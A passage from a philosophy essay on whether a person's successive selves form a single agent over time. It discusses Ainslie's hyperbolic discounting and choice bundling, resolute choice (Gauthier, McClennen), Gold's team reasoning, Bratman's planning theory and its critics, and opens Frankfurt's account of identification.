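Thoma illustrates the possible responses to such a conflict with a coffee break. At the start of the break, someone decides whether to watch an episode of a television series. If they watch it, they then decide whether to stop or to watch a second one, which would leave too little time for work. Their preferences change along the way:

before the first episode: one episode > none > two

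after the first episode: two episodes > one > none

after the break: one episode > none > two

The result depends on how they choose:

| Way of choosing | What the viewer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts on the plan that looks best and assumes that later selves will follow it | Two episodes |
| Sophisticated | Predicts what later selves will choose and picks the best result still within reach | No episodes |
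| Resolute | Picks the best plan at the start and carries it out against later preferences | One episode |

The sophisticated viewer knows that watching one episode would lead to watching two, so they watch none. This is odd because at all three times the viewer prefers one episode to none. Only the resolute viewer watches just one, and they must act against their preference at the second decision to do so.

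Sophistication would have been enough to prevent the loss at the hotel. If Monday's guest had foreseen that Tuesday's guest would pay to change back, Monday's guest would have kept the city room and the money. But as with the three days of trading, foresight doesn't combine the selves' rankings into one. If bargaining produces a single agent, we should look for that effect in cases like the coffee break, where the selves have to cooperate to get what they all prefer.

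### Ainslie on why preferences reverse

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that reversals of this kind follow from the way people and animals ordinarily discount. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, give the usual formula, in which k measures how steeply someone discounts:

value now = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

This formula describes a hyperbola. Suppose k is 1 and the delay is measured in days. This is far steeper than most people's discounting of money, but it keeps the numbers simple. Someone choosing between 40 now and 100 in two days values the larger reward at 100 ÷ 3 = 33.3, so they take the 40. Ten days earlier, the smaller reward was worth 40 ÷ 11 = 3.6 to them and the larger one 100 ÷ 13 = 7.7, so they would have planned to wait. Their preference reverses eight hours before the smaller reward becomes available, when both are worth 30.

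Now suppose that the same choice comes up every five days, and that the person decides about several occasions together:

| Choices taken together | Value of always taking the smaller reward | Value of always waiting for the larger one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| Two | 46.7 | 45.8 |
| Three | 50.3 | 53.5 |

Waiting loses 6.7 on the first occasion but gains 5.8 on the second and 4.1 on the third. The two gains together outweigh the loss, though neither does alone. The formula and the rewards are the same in every row, so the person becomes patient only by treating the choices as a series.

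As *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* explains, this effect occurs only with hyperbolic discounting. If each day's delay reduced a reward's value by the same proportion, adding more occasions would multiply the value of both policies by the same number, so the reward preferred for one occasion would also be preferred for all of them together.

Ainslie used this arithmetic to explain personal rules, such as never smoking or never having a second drink. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes a smoker who worries about her health and craves a cigarette. If she considers that cigarette alone, she smokes it, because the relief is immediate and the harm is small and distant. She may refuse it if she sees herself as deciding whether to be a smoker. On Ainslie's view, each choice also sets a precedent. A person who has resisted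 so far can expect to resist again, and a person who gives in has reason to expect more lapses. Willpower is then a bargain among successive selves, in which each self resists because a lapse would damage the prospects of the whole series.

This account explains well why a later self should keep a bargain with a self that no longer exists. The later self keeps the rule to protect rewards that are still to come, so it needn't care about the earlier self at all.

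But the present self would do better still if it could take the 40 and have its successors wait for the larger rewards. That would be worth 40 + 12.5 + 7.7 = 60.2, against 53.5 for keeping the rule. The rule is safe only if a lapse would probably destroy it. Suppose the successors will certainly keep the rule if the present self does, and will keep it with probability p if the present self lapses. Lapsing is then worth 60.2p + 50.3(1 − p), which exceeds 53.5 once p is more than about a third. So a person who thinks of a respectable excuse, such as a birthday, may lapse without expecting the rule to collapse. Thinking of a choice as one of a series can even weaken self-control, if it makes the person confident of choosing well on the other occasions.

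A known last occasion also undermines the bargain. If there are exactly three choices, the third self has no later rewards to protect and will take the 40. The second self can foresee this, so it has nothing to protect either, and the same reasoning applies to the first self. The bargain works best when nobody knows which occasion will be the last.

It also matters whether a lapse would cause later lapses or only be a sign of them. A smoker who lights up might weaken her resolve or just discover that it was already weak. In the second case, she could reason that refusing this cigarette wouldn't make her later selves any stronger. Newcomb's problem raises the same dispute, because leaving the $1,000 behind is a sign that the million is in the other box but doesn't put it there.

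### Experiments on bundled choices

Kirby and Guastello tested Ainslie's idea in 2001. Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues later tested it with smokers and non-smokers in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*. The review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* describes the experiments' shared design. A free group chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one on several occasions, for example today, in two weeks and in four weeks. A suggested group faced the same choices, but the experimenters told them at the start that their first choice would probably predict the later ones. A forced group made a single choice that settled the whole series. In both experiments, the suggested group discounted delayed rewards less than the free group, and the forced group discounted them less still. Three of the review's four bundling experiments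 found that bundling reduced discounting.

Those experiments had a weakness, because people discount large sums less than small ones and a bundle of rewards is usually larger than a single reward. Stein and Madden therefore kept the totals fixed. They asked 252 adults online to choose between a hypothetical $500 at once and $1,000 later, and adjusted the delay until the two were about equally attractive. They then divided the same sums into three or nine instalments, with the adjusted delay as the interval between them. After they excluded 30 people who had failed attention checks, the average acceptable delay was as follows:

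| Rewards per choice | Acceptable delay |
|---|---|
| One | 266 days |
| Three | 443 days |
| Nine | 715 days |

The averages were close to the hyperbolic formula's predictions, but individuals differed so much that the researchers couldn't establish that the predictions were accurate. Some of the questions were also rather unrealistic, since the longest possible delay with nine instalments would have put the last payment 225 years away.

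This is fairly good evidence that rewards in a series add up roughly as Ainslie supposed, but not evidence of a bargain, because a single choice settled the whole series and so no later self had a chance to break the agreement. *Building blocks of self-control* (2003) found that even rats choose larger, delayed rewards more often when one choice brings a whole series of rewards, and presumably they do so without making personal rules.

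The suggested groups are more relevant, since people in them remained free to change their minds, but their results are less secure. Stein and Madden point out that in Kirby and Guastello's experiment the suggestion had a significant effect when the reward was food, but not when it was money. The experimenters also gave people the idea that one choice predicts the next, which Ainslie thinks people arrive at by themselves. Lau, Ross and colleagues (2018) noted that economists had largely ignored bundling because no experiment that met economists' standards had isolated it, so they ran one. The results from the suggested groups make it likely that people bundle some of their choices, but they don't show whether the choosers were several selves in agreement or one person taking a longer view.

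### Gauthier on keeping a resolution

Ainslie's selves keep their bargain only while it serves what they currently want. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen made the stronger claim that it can be rational to carry out a resolution even when it goes against one's present preferences. Thoma examines both defences in detail.

Gauthier begins with Hume's example of two farmers. Farmer A's crop ripens first. Both farmers would rather help each other than harvest alone, but once B has helped with A's crop, A would gain by staying at home. B can foresee this and won't help, so both harvest alone. They would both do better if A could sincerely promise to return the help, but A can do that only if he is the sort of person who keeps such promises. Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by how well they serve a person's preferences, and judge each act by whether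 the best way of deliberating recommends it.

He tests a resolution by comparing how well the person will do by carrying it out with how well they would have done if they had never made it. Without a resolution, the television viewer would have been sophisticated and watched nothing. After the first episode, the viewer still prefers one episode to none, so the resolution passes the test and they should stop.

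Thoma objects that the viewer's preferences change, unlike the farmers'. Being able to make a believable promise is an advantage by farmer A's unchanging preferences. But after the first episode, the viewer prefers two episodes to one, and by that preference the best way of deliberating is one that permits a second episode. Gauthier wants to keep the new preferences from determining the act, but they also determine which way of deliberating is best.

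Gauthier later pointed out that tempted people often keep their preferences about more distant choices. The viewer may want a second episode today but hope to watch only one tomorrow. He thought the best policy was to act on these distant preferences every time. Thoma replies that the tempted viewer would prefer a policy of following them every day except today. Taking the best means to one's ends doesn't rule out a policy with one exception. This policy corresponds to the 60.2 that tempted Ainslie's self, but Gauthier can't reject it by appealing to bad effects, since he wants the resolution to be binding even when breaking it would do no further harm.

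Thoma accepts that often the viewer may never really have stopped wanting to be moderate, and the wish for another episode may have been a passing confusion. In that case, the viewer should stop simply because they want to, and Gauthier's argument is unnecessary. The argument also can't explain how selves with different desires become one agent, because these selves had the same underlying desires.

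### McClennen on cooperation between selves

McClennen calls the selves time-slices, but they deliberate and act, so they are temporal selves in the sense used here. He considers a resolution justified when, compared with sophisticated choice, it makes at least one self better off by that self's own preferences and makes none worse off. The viewer's selves all prefer watching one episode to watching none, so stopping after one benefits them all. McClennen adds that a full theory would have to say how the selves should divide such gains fairly.

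This argument does not cover some cases that look like ordinary temptation. In another of Thoma's examples, she would prefer now not to eat a poppy-seed pastry this afternoon, but knows that she will want it at four o'clock and can do nothing to prevent it. Her present and afternoon selves disagree, and there is no wasteful precaution that they could avoid by cooperating. So McClennen gives the afternoon self no reason to resist.

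Thoma's main objection is a dilemma. If the selves are separate agents, the self who has to refuse the second episode never agreed to the resolution, since that self didn't exist when the resolution was made. It is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has finished his harvest without being asked. Returning the favour might be kind, but the farmer's own ends don't require it. If the selves are instead stages of one agent, the new preferences would normally replace the old ones. If the neighbour took a sudden dislike to the farmer and no longer wanted any help, it would be bizarre for the farmer to insist on helping. In the same way, a person has no evident reason to serve preferences that they have given up.

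Thoma says the argument works only if the later preferences don't override the earlier ones and the later self recognises the resolution as its own. She doesn't see how both conditions could be met at once.

A defender of McClennen could reply that cooperation doesn't always need an agreement. People who inherit a well-kept park may have a duty to look after it, although they never promised to. That seems right, but it is a duty of fairness, and McClennen wanted to show that keeping a resolution serves the later self's own ends. A defender could also reply that the later self has successors too, and will need their cooperation tomorrow. This is a better reason to stop watching, but it is Ainslie's reason, and it doesn't apply when a lapse would have no effect on tomorrow.

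A familiar objection, from the philosopher Michael Bratman, is that the earlier self is no longer there to cooperate with. Thoma doesn't think this is decisive, because on some views we can benefit people after their deaths by giving them what they wanted. If so, the earlier self can still gain from the bargain. The harder problem is giving the present self a reason to keep it.

### Gold on the person as a team

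In *Guard against temptation*, Natalie Gold tries to meet both of Thoma's conditions by distinguishing the self at a moment from the person over time. She draws on the theory of team reasoning, which economists and philosophers developed to explain how different people cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who asks "what should I do?" will conclude that they should betray the other. But a player who asks "what should we do?" can see that both should cooperate, and then does their part. Similarly, a tempted self can ask what the person over time should do, and what its own part in that is.

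Gold argues that this is more than caring about one's other selves. Suppose a student must study on three evenings to pass an exam. Each evening of study lowers the selves' total utility by 2 units, and passing raises it by 12. Monday's self cares about all the selves equally. If it expects the others not to study, it should not study either, because its effort would be wasted. If it expects them to study, it should study too. Equal concern can therefore support studying on all three evenings or on none. A self that reasons as a member of the team instead looks for the best combination of actions, finds that studying on all three evenings gives a net gain of 12 − 6 = 6 units, and so studies on Monday.

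It would be rash to begin if the other selves were unlikely to do the same. The theory allows for this with a probability, ω, that any given member will identify with the team. Assume that the student stops studying as soon as passing has become impossible. If Monday's self studies, the expected result for the person is:

12ω² − (2 + 2ω + 2ω²)

This comes to 4.3 when ω is 0.9, so the plan is worth starting. If ω is only 0.5, it comes to −0.5, and the plan is not worth starting even by the team's own reasoning. So a self can form an intention for its successors without being sure they will follow it. Gold compares the first self to a football coach who works out the plan and gives the players their parts. The later selves only have to remember their instructions, and remembering them may also make those selves more likely to identify with the person.

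Gold replies to Thoma that each condition holds at a different level. Among the selves, later preferences replace earlier ones. But the person also has a ranking, and in a case of temptation that ranking doesn't change. The viewer's tempted self prefers two episodes, the person still prefers one, and a self that identifies with the person can regard the resolution as its own. Gold compares the selves to a nation's successive governments, each of which can repeal the laws it inherits, though those laws remain in force until one does.

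This is the most convincing account of what cooperation between selves might be like. It works best for temptation, because the preference a person has both before and after being tempted is a natural choice for the ranking of the person as a whole. It is harder to apply to the hotel guest. If the guest wanted the sea on Monday and has wanted the city ever since, we can't say whether the person changed their mind or a momentary self departed from what the person wanted. Gold treats changes of mind by the person as a separate question, and warns that a tempted self may persuade itself that the person has changed when only the self has. To tell the difference, we need to know the person's ranking, and we can't work that out from the selves' rankings.

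### Why these selves?

Gold doesn't claim that a self must identify with the person to be rational. Taking the best means to one's ends requires having ends, and a self that identifies with the person has different ends from one that doesn't. A self that identifies with the person should therefore stop watching, while one that doesn't may as well go on. She makes the same point against Gauthier and McClennen, who say we should deliberate in the way that best serves our concerns. They need to explain why the person's concerns should count, rather than those of the present self or of humanity as a whole.

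Team reasoning guides what the members of a team do, but it doesn't determine who the members are. Monday's guest could join a team with Tuesday's guest, with a spouse, or with everyone staying at the hotel. Gold's nation already has borders and citizens when a new government takes office. She also mentions William James's comparison of a person's past and future selves to a herd of cattle with the same brand. The brand lets the owner recognise the animals, but it doesn't make them the owner's. If identification works like the brand, it helps a self recognise which other selves belong with it, but something else must make them belong.

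Ainslie's account has the same gap, though it is less obvious. His formula adds up the discounted values of rewards that will go to the same human being and leaves out rewards that will go to other people. This realistically describes what most people care about, but it assumes that the present self already cares about those later selves before any bargaining begins. The bargain therefore can't be what makes them one agent.

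In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) discuss a related problem. When a person's selves disagree, economists who want to improve that person's life have to decide whose preference counts. They consider giving authority to the present self, to the first self if it can somehow make a contract with selves who don't exist yet, or to the majority, which might be 51 selves against 49. They find all of these rules arbitrary, and argue that we must first establish what makes an individual persist over time. Their argument is about whose preferences deserve respect, but it also matters for bargaining, because we have to know which selves belong to the person before they can bargain, just as we do before they can vote.

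A game theorist could answer that circumstances choose the selves' partners for them. Monday's guest and Tuesday's guest share a body, a memory and a bank account, and nobody else can use Monday's room key or suffer from Monday's hangover. This is a sensible explanation of why people mostly bargain with their own later selves, but it would apply to any choosers who depended on one another as closely. A shop might get a new manager every five days and pay all its former managers a share of later profits. Each manager can take a quick gain of 40 or make an investment that returns 100 two days later, and each discounts later profits by Ainslie's formula. If each manager expects a lapse to set a precedent, they will all invest, for the same reason that the patient selves wait. The shop will be well run, and one could reasonably call it an agent, but the managers will still be several people,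 each with their own point of view.

### Selves who distrust one another

A bargain is stable, or an equilibrium in game theory, when no party can do better by changing only its own conduct, given what it correctly expects the others to do. If the choice between 40 and 100 recurs with no known end, it has more than one equilibrium. In one, each self waits for the larger reward as long as every earlier self has done so, and a single lapse ends the practice for good. In another, every self takes the smaller reward whatever the earlier ones did. Each self then correctly expects its successors to take the 40 whatever it does, so it compares 40 with 33.3, and the best it can do alone is take the 40 too.

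The forum post *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents* gives a more everyday example. Dean thinks of himself as hard-working and stays up late every night to work. He would get more done if he slept, but he doesn't believe that tomorrow's Dean would make good use of an early night. The post also describes an agent whose selves all keep to a strict and wasteful routine because each expects its successors to punish any departure from it. The successors might not carry out the punishment, since they would also suffer from it. The distrust among the selves who always take 40 is stable without any such threat.

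The post suggests that people usually avoid these traps by relying on an identity rather than by calculating. A recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink because she now thinks of herself as sober, without estimating how a lapse would affect her later choices. The economist Thomas Schelling noted that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whatever option stands out, and an identity could stand out to all of a person's selves. This conjecture is plausible as psychology, but the identity helps only if the later selves also take it as theirs. Luca Ferrero similarly distinguishes selves who merely cooperate from selves who are integrated.

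An identity can also sustain a bad pattern, as Dean's does. His selves distrust one another and waste each other's efforts, yet most people would describe him as one man with a bad habit rather than a series of men who get on badly. If they are right, Dean is one agent even without a successful bargain, so such a bargain isn't what makes him one.

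## Can plans and commitments hold an agent together?

Michael Bratman's planning theory starts from people's ordinary ability to settle today what they will do later. Someone who decides to take a holiday usually goes when the time comes, without bargaining with their later self. If decisions can carry over from one day to the next in this way, plans may tie successive selves together more directly than bargains can.

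Suppose that on Monday the hotel guest came to prefer the seaside room and also decided to spend that week in August by the sea, changing the booking as a first step. The guest now has an intention as well as a preference. People often want two things they know they can't both have, such as being by the sea and being in the city in the same week, but it would be a mistake to intend both.

The guest's plan is partial. It fixes the week and the town but not the train, the packing or what to do if it rains. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, describes how such plans shape later thinking. The plan settles a question, so the guest can stop comparing the rooms and tell a friend on the coast when to expect a visit. It raises questions about means, such as how to get there and who will feed the cat. It also rules out options that are incompatible with it. If a colleague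 offers a ticket for a concert in the city that week, the guest needn't weigh the concert against a swim. Unless something new comes up, the guest goes on filling in the details without asking again whether to make the trip.

In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) holds that rationality requires a person's plans to be consistent, to include the means needed to carry them out, and to be stable over time. The first two requirements apply at a single moment, so someone who intends at noon to go to the coast but refuses at noon to travel there is incoherent at noon. Only stability connects a person's plans at different times, so Hedden, who rejects all basic requirements that span time, would deny that stability is a basic requirement.

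### Why not decide again every morning?

Bratman first defended stability by pointing to the limits of human deliberation. Thinking takes time, and people rarely have all the information they need. Suppose the guest needs half an hour to compare the sea with the city, and the trip is sixty days away. A guest who started over every morning would spend thirty hours on the question, and the friend on the coast could never count on the visit.

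This defence wouldn't apply to a "frictionless deliberator", Bratman's name for an imaginary agent that can work out what to do instantly and with full information. Ferrero (2012) discusses such agents in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* and supposes that their values are also stable. They aren't all-powerful, so a week's holiday still takes them a week, but they don't need to settle anything in advance. If a frictionless guest forgot Monday's decision, it would reach the same conclusion on Tuesday and on every day until August.

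So human beings need stable plans partly because they think slowly and know little. But the frictionless guest keeps reaching the same answer only because its values stay the same. If they changed on Monday night, it would choose the city on Tuesday, and by its new values it would be right to. The defence from human limits gives it no reason to keep to its earlier choice. Even for ordinary people, that defence shows only that they shouldn't waste time reconsidering what follows from their values when those values haven't changed.

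Bratman came to think the defence too weak even for that purpose. In a review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, the philosopher Elijah Millgram compares the difficulty to an old objection to rule-utilitarianism, the view that one should follow the rules that generally have the best results. If a lie would clearly do good, refusing to tell it looks like worship of the rule. Similarly, a habit of not reconsidering may be useful overall, but if the guest can see in ten seconds on Tuesday that the plan is poor, keeping it because the habit is useful looks like worship of the plan.

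Ferrero finds that one requirement would remain even for frictionless deliberators. Anyone who intends an activity that takes time must believe that, as long as they can continue, they will freely go on approving of it until it is finished. Suppose Monday's guest is sure that they will be bored by the third day and will stay only if a friend hides their return ticket. They should either revise that belief or give up the intention. They could still arrange to be stuck at the coast for a week, but they couldn't intend the week as a single activity that they would willingly carry through.

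Ferrero adds a requirement about memory for people with ordinary limits. He treats a remembered intention as a summary of earlier reasoning. Tuesday's guest should keep the plan if they have little time to deliberate, remember it correctly and believe it is still well supported, unless they switch to something they consider equally well supported. A guest who had forgotten the plan would violate no requirement if they didn't follow it.

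Both requirements concern what a person believes and intends at a single moment. Monday's guest must expect to keep approving of the trip, but that expectation gives Tuesday's guest no reason to approve of it. Ferrero accepts this limit. Someone who faces a massive and permanent change of values, like Parfit's Russian nobleman, can only deal with their later conduct "as if it were that of a different agent". Milder changes, such as a passing reluctance, may need only a reminder or a nudge that the person would welcome at the time.

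### Governing oneself over time

Bratman's later defence appeals to self-governance. He holds that people govern themselves at a given time when their own standpoint guides what they do and is coherent enough to show where the person stands, in Harry Frankfurt's phrase. To govern themselves over time, they must do this at each relevant point. Ulysses managed his future behaviour by having his crew tie him to the mast, but he wasn't governing himself while the sirens sang.

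Bratman adds that the plans at different times must refer to one another, because a series of unconnected choosers could each govern themselves for a day. When the guest buys a train ticket on Tuesday, they do it as part of the plan they made on Monday, when they assumed they would fill in such details later. A broad plan can continue while a narrower one changes. A guest who switches from the coast to a lake may still be carrying out a plan to rest for a week.

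Bratman explains why these connections matter by comparing them with the connections among people who act together. Suppose two friends plan the trip. Each intends that they go, and that they go partly because the other intends it too. They make their detailed plans fit together. Each knows that the other's intention depends on their own and believes that they will go if both keep their intentions, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Bratman finds a similar pattern in a guest who travels alone. On Monday, the guest intends to go by acting on the intention they will still have in August, and in August they intend to carry out what they decided on Monday. The comparison is only partial, because nothing the guest does in August can affect Monday.

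These connections support a modest presumption in favour of existing plans. In Bratman's version of Sartre's example, the young man decides to stay with his mother and later switches to fighting with the Free French. He thinks the two values can't be compared, and each choice fits something he cares about, so he governs himself both times. But he could have kept to his plan without acting against his values, and by switching he broke the connection between his earlier and later plans. Bratman concludes that he governed himself less over time than he might have. If the guest found the sea and the city just as hard to compare, changing the booking on Tuesday would also mean less self-governance over time, in addition to costing $50.

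Ferrero disagrees. If two options still have equal support after we account for the drawbacks of switching, either is a reasonable choice, and sticking with the original because of what one has already put into it is the sunk-cost fallacy. A habit of switching back and forth wastes effort, which is a good reason for a general policy against it, but that doesn't make each switch irrational. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, describe a shopper who thinks a red shirt and a blue one equally good and keeps changing the order. The shopper is indecisive but makes every choice from the same point of view. The objection seems right for shirts and hotel rooms. Someone who spent years switching between caring for a mother and serving in an army would do little good to either, but, as Ferrero says, that harm comes from the whole pattern.

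Temptation is harder for Bratman to explain. Suppose that on Tuesday the guest sees a poster for an exhibition and now thinks the city would be better, though they know this enthusiasm will be gone by the weekend. If they keep the seaside booking, as a resolute chooser would, they act against their present evaluation, which looks like a failure to govern themselves on Tuesday. If they switch, they break the connection with Monday's plan.

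Bratman's solution is that the guest may also aim to govern their own life over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exhibition puts the city 3 points ahead of the sea. If this aim matters enough to the guest to add 4 points to keeping the plan, the guest's standpoint on Tuesday as a whole favours the sea, and the guest can go there without acting against it. If the aim adds only 2, that standpoint still favours the city, and Bratman accepts that people sometimes drop a plan for this reason.

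Bratman attributes this end to people who plan because it best explains how they can resist temptation and still govern themselves. A mere liking for steadfastness could also explain this, but Bratman wants something more worth having than tidiness. Millgram doubts that the end is so common. Many people long for uncontrollable passion, work for employers with arbitrary whims, or rearrange their day by phone from minute to minute. He also points out that an officer who carries out someone else's orders needs coherent plans as much as anyone does, so it is odd to explain that need by self-governance. Millgram notes that Bratman at one point limits the argument to people who care about governing themselves. But then a person may lack this end at some times, just as they may lack Thoma's desire for stability.

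### Regret when the plan is over

The aim of governing oneself over time might also support absurd plans. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two but do no lasting harm. The billionaire can detect intentions and pays in the morning, so by noon you would already have the money and drinking would only make you ill. Yet drinking would preserve the connection between your plans, so the aim of self-governance seems to give you a reason to drink.

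Bratman avoids this result with a no-regret condition. It concerns "plan's end", the later time from which a person looks back on the whole undertaking. Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, sets out the difference that Bratman sees between the puzzle and ordinary temptation:

| Case | If you carry out the plan | If you abandon the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | You expect not to regret it | You expect to regret it |
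| Toxin | You expect to regret it | You expect not to regret it |

Bratman uses the contrast to explain why you can't even intend to drink, and why drinking would not be a way of governing yourself. For the guest, the condition's answer depends on how long the change lasts. If the interest in the exhibition will pass, the guest can expect to be glad in September that they went to the coast. If they have come to prefer cities for good, they can expect to regret the week by the sea, and they are no longer bound by the plan.

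This advice is sensible for holidays, but it means that the presumption in favour of existing plans no longer applies after a lasting change of evaluative standpoint. That is the case where we most needed something to connect Monday's guest with Tuesday's. Like Gold's team reasoning, the presumption works best for passing temptations.

Hinchman thinks that expected regret is the wrong test. Suppose you are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents. You plan to spend a week with them first, to show them that you love them, although you expect to regret that week ever after. Bratman's condition, as he states it, implies that you can't form this plan, but obviously you can. Hinchman concludes that the test should be how you would look back on the plan from a future that you project when you form it, in which you still make sense of the plan as you do now. You needn't expect to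 live in that future.

This works for the cult case, but only because we can already tell that hating your parents would not continue your present outlook. We are less sure what to project for a guest who slowly loses interest in swimming and becomes interested in museums. To decide whether that later person's regret counts, we need to know whether their outlook continues the guest's, and we can't find that out by projecting a future.

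The question in Hinchman's title expresses the kind of regret he has in mind, which is regret at having trusted your own earlier decision. You could feel it even if things turned out well. In his view, when you form an intention, you invite your later self to trust you, and you hold yourself accountable for that trust. He contrasts this accountability with attributability, which concerns whether an action really belongs to a person or only to some force within them. As he reads Bratman, a plan may rightly override second thoughts when following it would make the action attributable to the person.

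Hinchman's counterexample is an addict who has resolved to quit but also plans to buy drugs. The purchase may not be fully attributable to him. But if he runs away from the dealer's door out of fear while still planning to buy, he has fallen short by the standards of that plan. Hinchman concludes that the plan can be stable even if the purchase isn't fully attributable to the addict, as long as he claims the purchase as his own in making the plan.

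Bratman could reply that his account is about self-governance, and that the addict plans without governing himself. Even so, Hinchman's example makes it harder to explain an agent's unity by the stability of plans. The addict has a stable plan to quit and a stable plan to buy, and for each he imagines a future in which he is glad to have carried it out. If a stable plan were what made someone one agent, the addict would be two agents. Hinchman, however, doubts that a theory of self-governance needs to settle what makes someone the same person over time.

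### Whose decision was it?

Monday's plan may make Monday's guest and Tuesday's guest one agent, or it may guide Tuesday's guest only because they already accept it as their own. Some philosophers have raised a related worry about autonomy. If Tuesday's guest simply does what Monday's guest decided, they seem to be taking orders from a former self, but if they reconsider every decision, nobody can decide anything in advance.

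David Velleman and Sarah Paul answer, in different ways, that a decision gives the later self a new reason to follow it. Paul argues that people who don't follow through on their decisions lose confidence that they can carry out future ones. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that the guest, who decided to go to the coast because they like swimming, would then be going partly to protect their ability to make effective decisions. Giving people reasons can also be a way of manipulating them, as when a robber demands your money or your life.

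The same objection applies to requirements of rationality. Suppose you are determined to clean your whole house today, and I scatter my dirty laundry on your floor and block the doors so that you can't get rid of it. You must now either wash my clothes or give up your plan, so I have used a good requirement to manipulate you. Ferrero had earlier proposed that people divide deliberation among different times and rely on whichever time was best for it. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that this makes a past decision too much like an expert's advice. Someone who decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch could judge their appetite better at noon, but they can still act on the decision autonomously.

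Nefsky and Tenenbaum think the worry combines two incompatible views of agency. An earlier self can seem to manipulate a later one only if the two are different agents. But if they are different agents, the earlier self can at most advise, persuade or force the later one, and can't form an intention for the later one to act on. If one agent lasts from Monday to August, the guest who boards the train is acting on their own decision, so there is no puzzle.

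This view seems right about autonomy, but it assumes a lasting agent. Nefsky and Tenenbaum say so themselves, and they take no position on what makes someone the same person over time. They also hold that people who act on an old decision after changing their minds are not acting autonomously. So even if the guest is one agent, Monday's plan can guide them on Tuesday only as long as they haven't rejected it.

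Bratman makes the same assumption. He writes that a self-governing person acts "together" with themselves at other times, but he means this as a metaphor and keeps the commonsense view that "there is one agent who acts at different times". He also observes that a person's activity over time is even closer to the building of a cathedral over several generations, where influence also runs only from earlier to later. Masons who finish a tower fit their work to the plans of people long dead. If such connections can link different people, they can't be what makes one person a single agent over time.

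Still, a plan connects earlier and later selves more closely than a bargain does, because an intention that lasts overnight helps to cause the later action. For Bratman, a person's plans also include policies about how much weight to give different considerations. A guest with a policy of putting rest before sightseeing will tend to weigh the rooms on Tuesday much as they did on Monday, so planning can help explain why an evaluative standpoint lasts. But a plan seems to bind a later self only if that self already accepts it. If Tuesday's guest thinks the policy only made sense last year, when they were exhausted, it binds them no more than Monday's preference for the sea.

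### Lives without a single plan

Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, questions whether a person's life needs this kind of unity. On Bratman's view, long-lasting policies about what counts as a reason help make someone the same person over time, and Bratman suggests that they therefore speak for that person. Millgram thinks this step needs an argument. A police force may hold a state together, but the state doesn't always endorse what the police endorse. He imagines spending his summers refining a policy for giving away a fortune he will never have. The fantasy connects his later years with his earlier ones, but it doesn't speak for him.

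Millgram bases his main argument on how people live. They adapt to a particular setting, such as a profession, by adopting standards and policies that work there, but they often have to move to another setting where those policies don't work. His example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s, whose policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of career decisions. The supervisor says things will get better. To save himself, the professor has to see that his policies are wrong "all the way down", including his policies about when to change his policies. Millgram says that if the professor flees the country, he is thinking for himself, yet Bratman's account doesn't show how that decision could be fully his own.

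Millgram rejects the suggestion that the professor needs a broader policy, such as stopping to think again in any emergency. He argues that people can't prepare a policy for circumstances they can't anticipate, and that a policy broad enough to cover everything would be a thoughtless one. Bratman replied in the same volume as Millgram's essay. According to *Rational and Social Agency*, a review of that volume in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he insists that some very high-level, plan-like commitment must guide such a change if it is to count as self-governed. The professor may have had such a commitment, since he presumably wanted all along to stay alive and do worthwhile work. But almost everyone else at his university wanted that too, so a commitment general enough to survive the change does little to connect him with his own past.

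Millgram concludes that human lives normally come in segments, each with its own policies, and that plans don't usually join one segment to the next. For now, he says only that the segments all belong to one person who is extended in time, which he treats as a placeholder. He compares people to butterflies. A butterfly is the same animal as the caterpillar it used to be, despite the break in psychology, because that kind of change is part of how butterflies live. Similarly, someone who grows bored with philosophy and takes up another career still has a stake in how the new life goes, provided that signals such as boredom and frustration guided the change properly. This is a believable picture of many careers, but it relies on the person rather than a plan to connect the segments.

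The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that the professor's break with his past may be his own because he judges that he has been getting things wrong. This explanation fits the case better than a very general plan does, but it assumes that the policies he is rejecting were his. His daughter could judge the same policies just as mistaken and have nothing to admit, whereas the professor has something to admit because he regards those policies as having been his.

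## Does an agent unify itself by identifying with its past and future?

Several philosophers think an agent becomes unified by identification, which means taking a desire, a plan or an earlier standpoint as its own. The professor, for example, could have looked back on his old policies as if a stranger had followed them. Instead he treated them as his own mistakes, and this may have helped to make him one agent with the man who followed them.

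### Frankfurt on wanting what one wants

Harry Frankfurt first developed the idea of identification to describe an agent at a single moment, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug and hates the craving. He has two first-order desires, to take the drug and to refrain, and a second-order desire that the desire to refrain be the one that moves him. If he takes the drug, he feels defeated by the craving, although both desires were his in the sense that they occurred in his mind. Another addict is happy with his craving and would revive it if it faded. A third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

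As Scanlon explains, Frankfurt holds that the happy addict takes the drug freely and is responsible for taking it, but lacks free will, because the desire he acts on only happens to be one he wants to act on.

Identification in this sense depends on the ability to reflect on one's own mind. Frankfurt (2005) describes how people can observe what goes on in their minds, approve or disapprove of it, and want to stay as they are or to be different. Monday's hotel guest might notice that they like the sea and be glad that they do.

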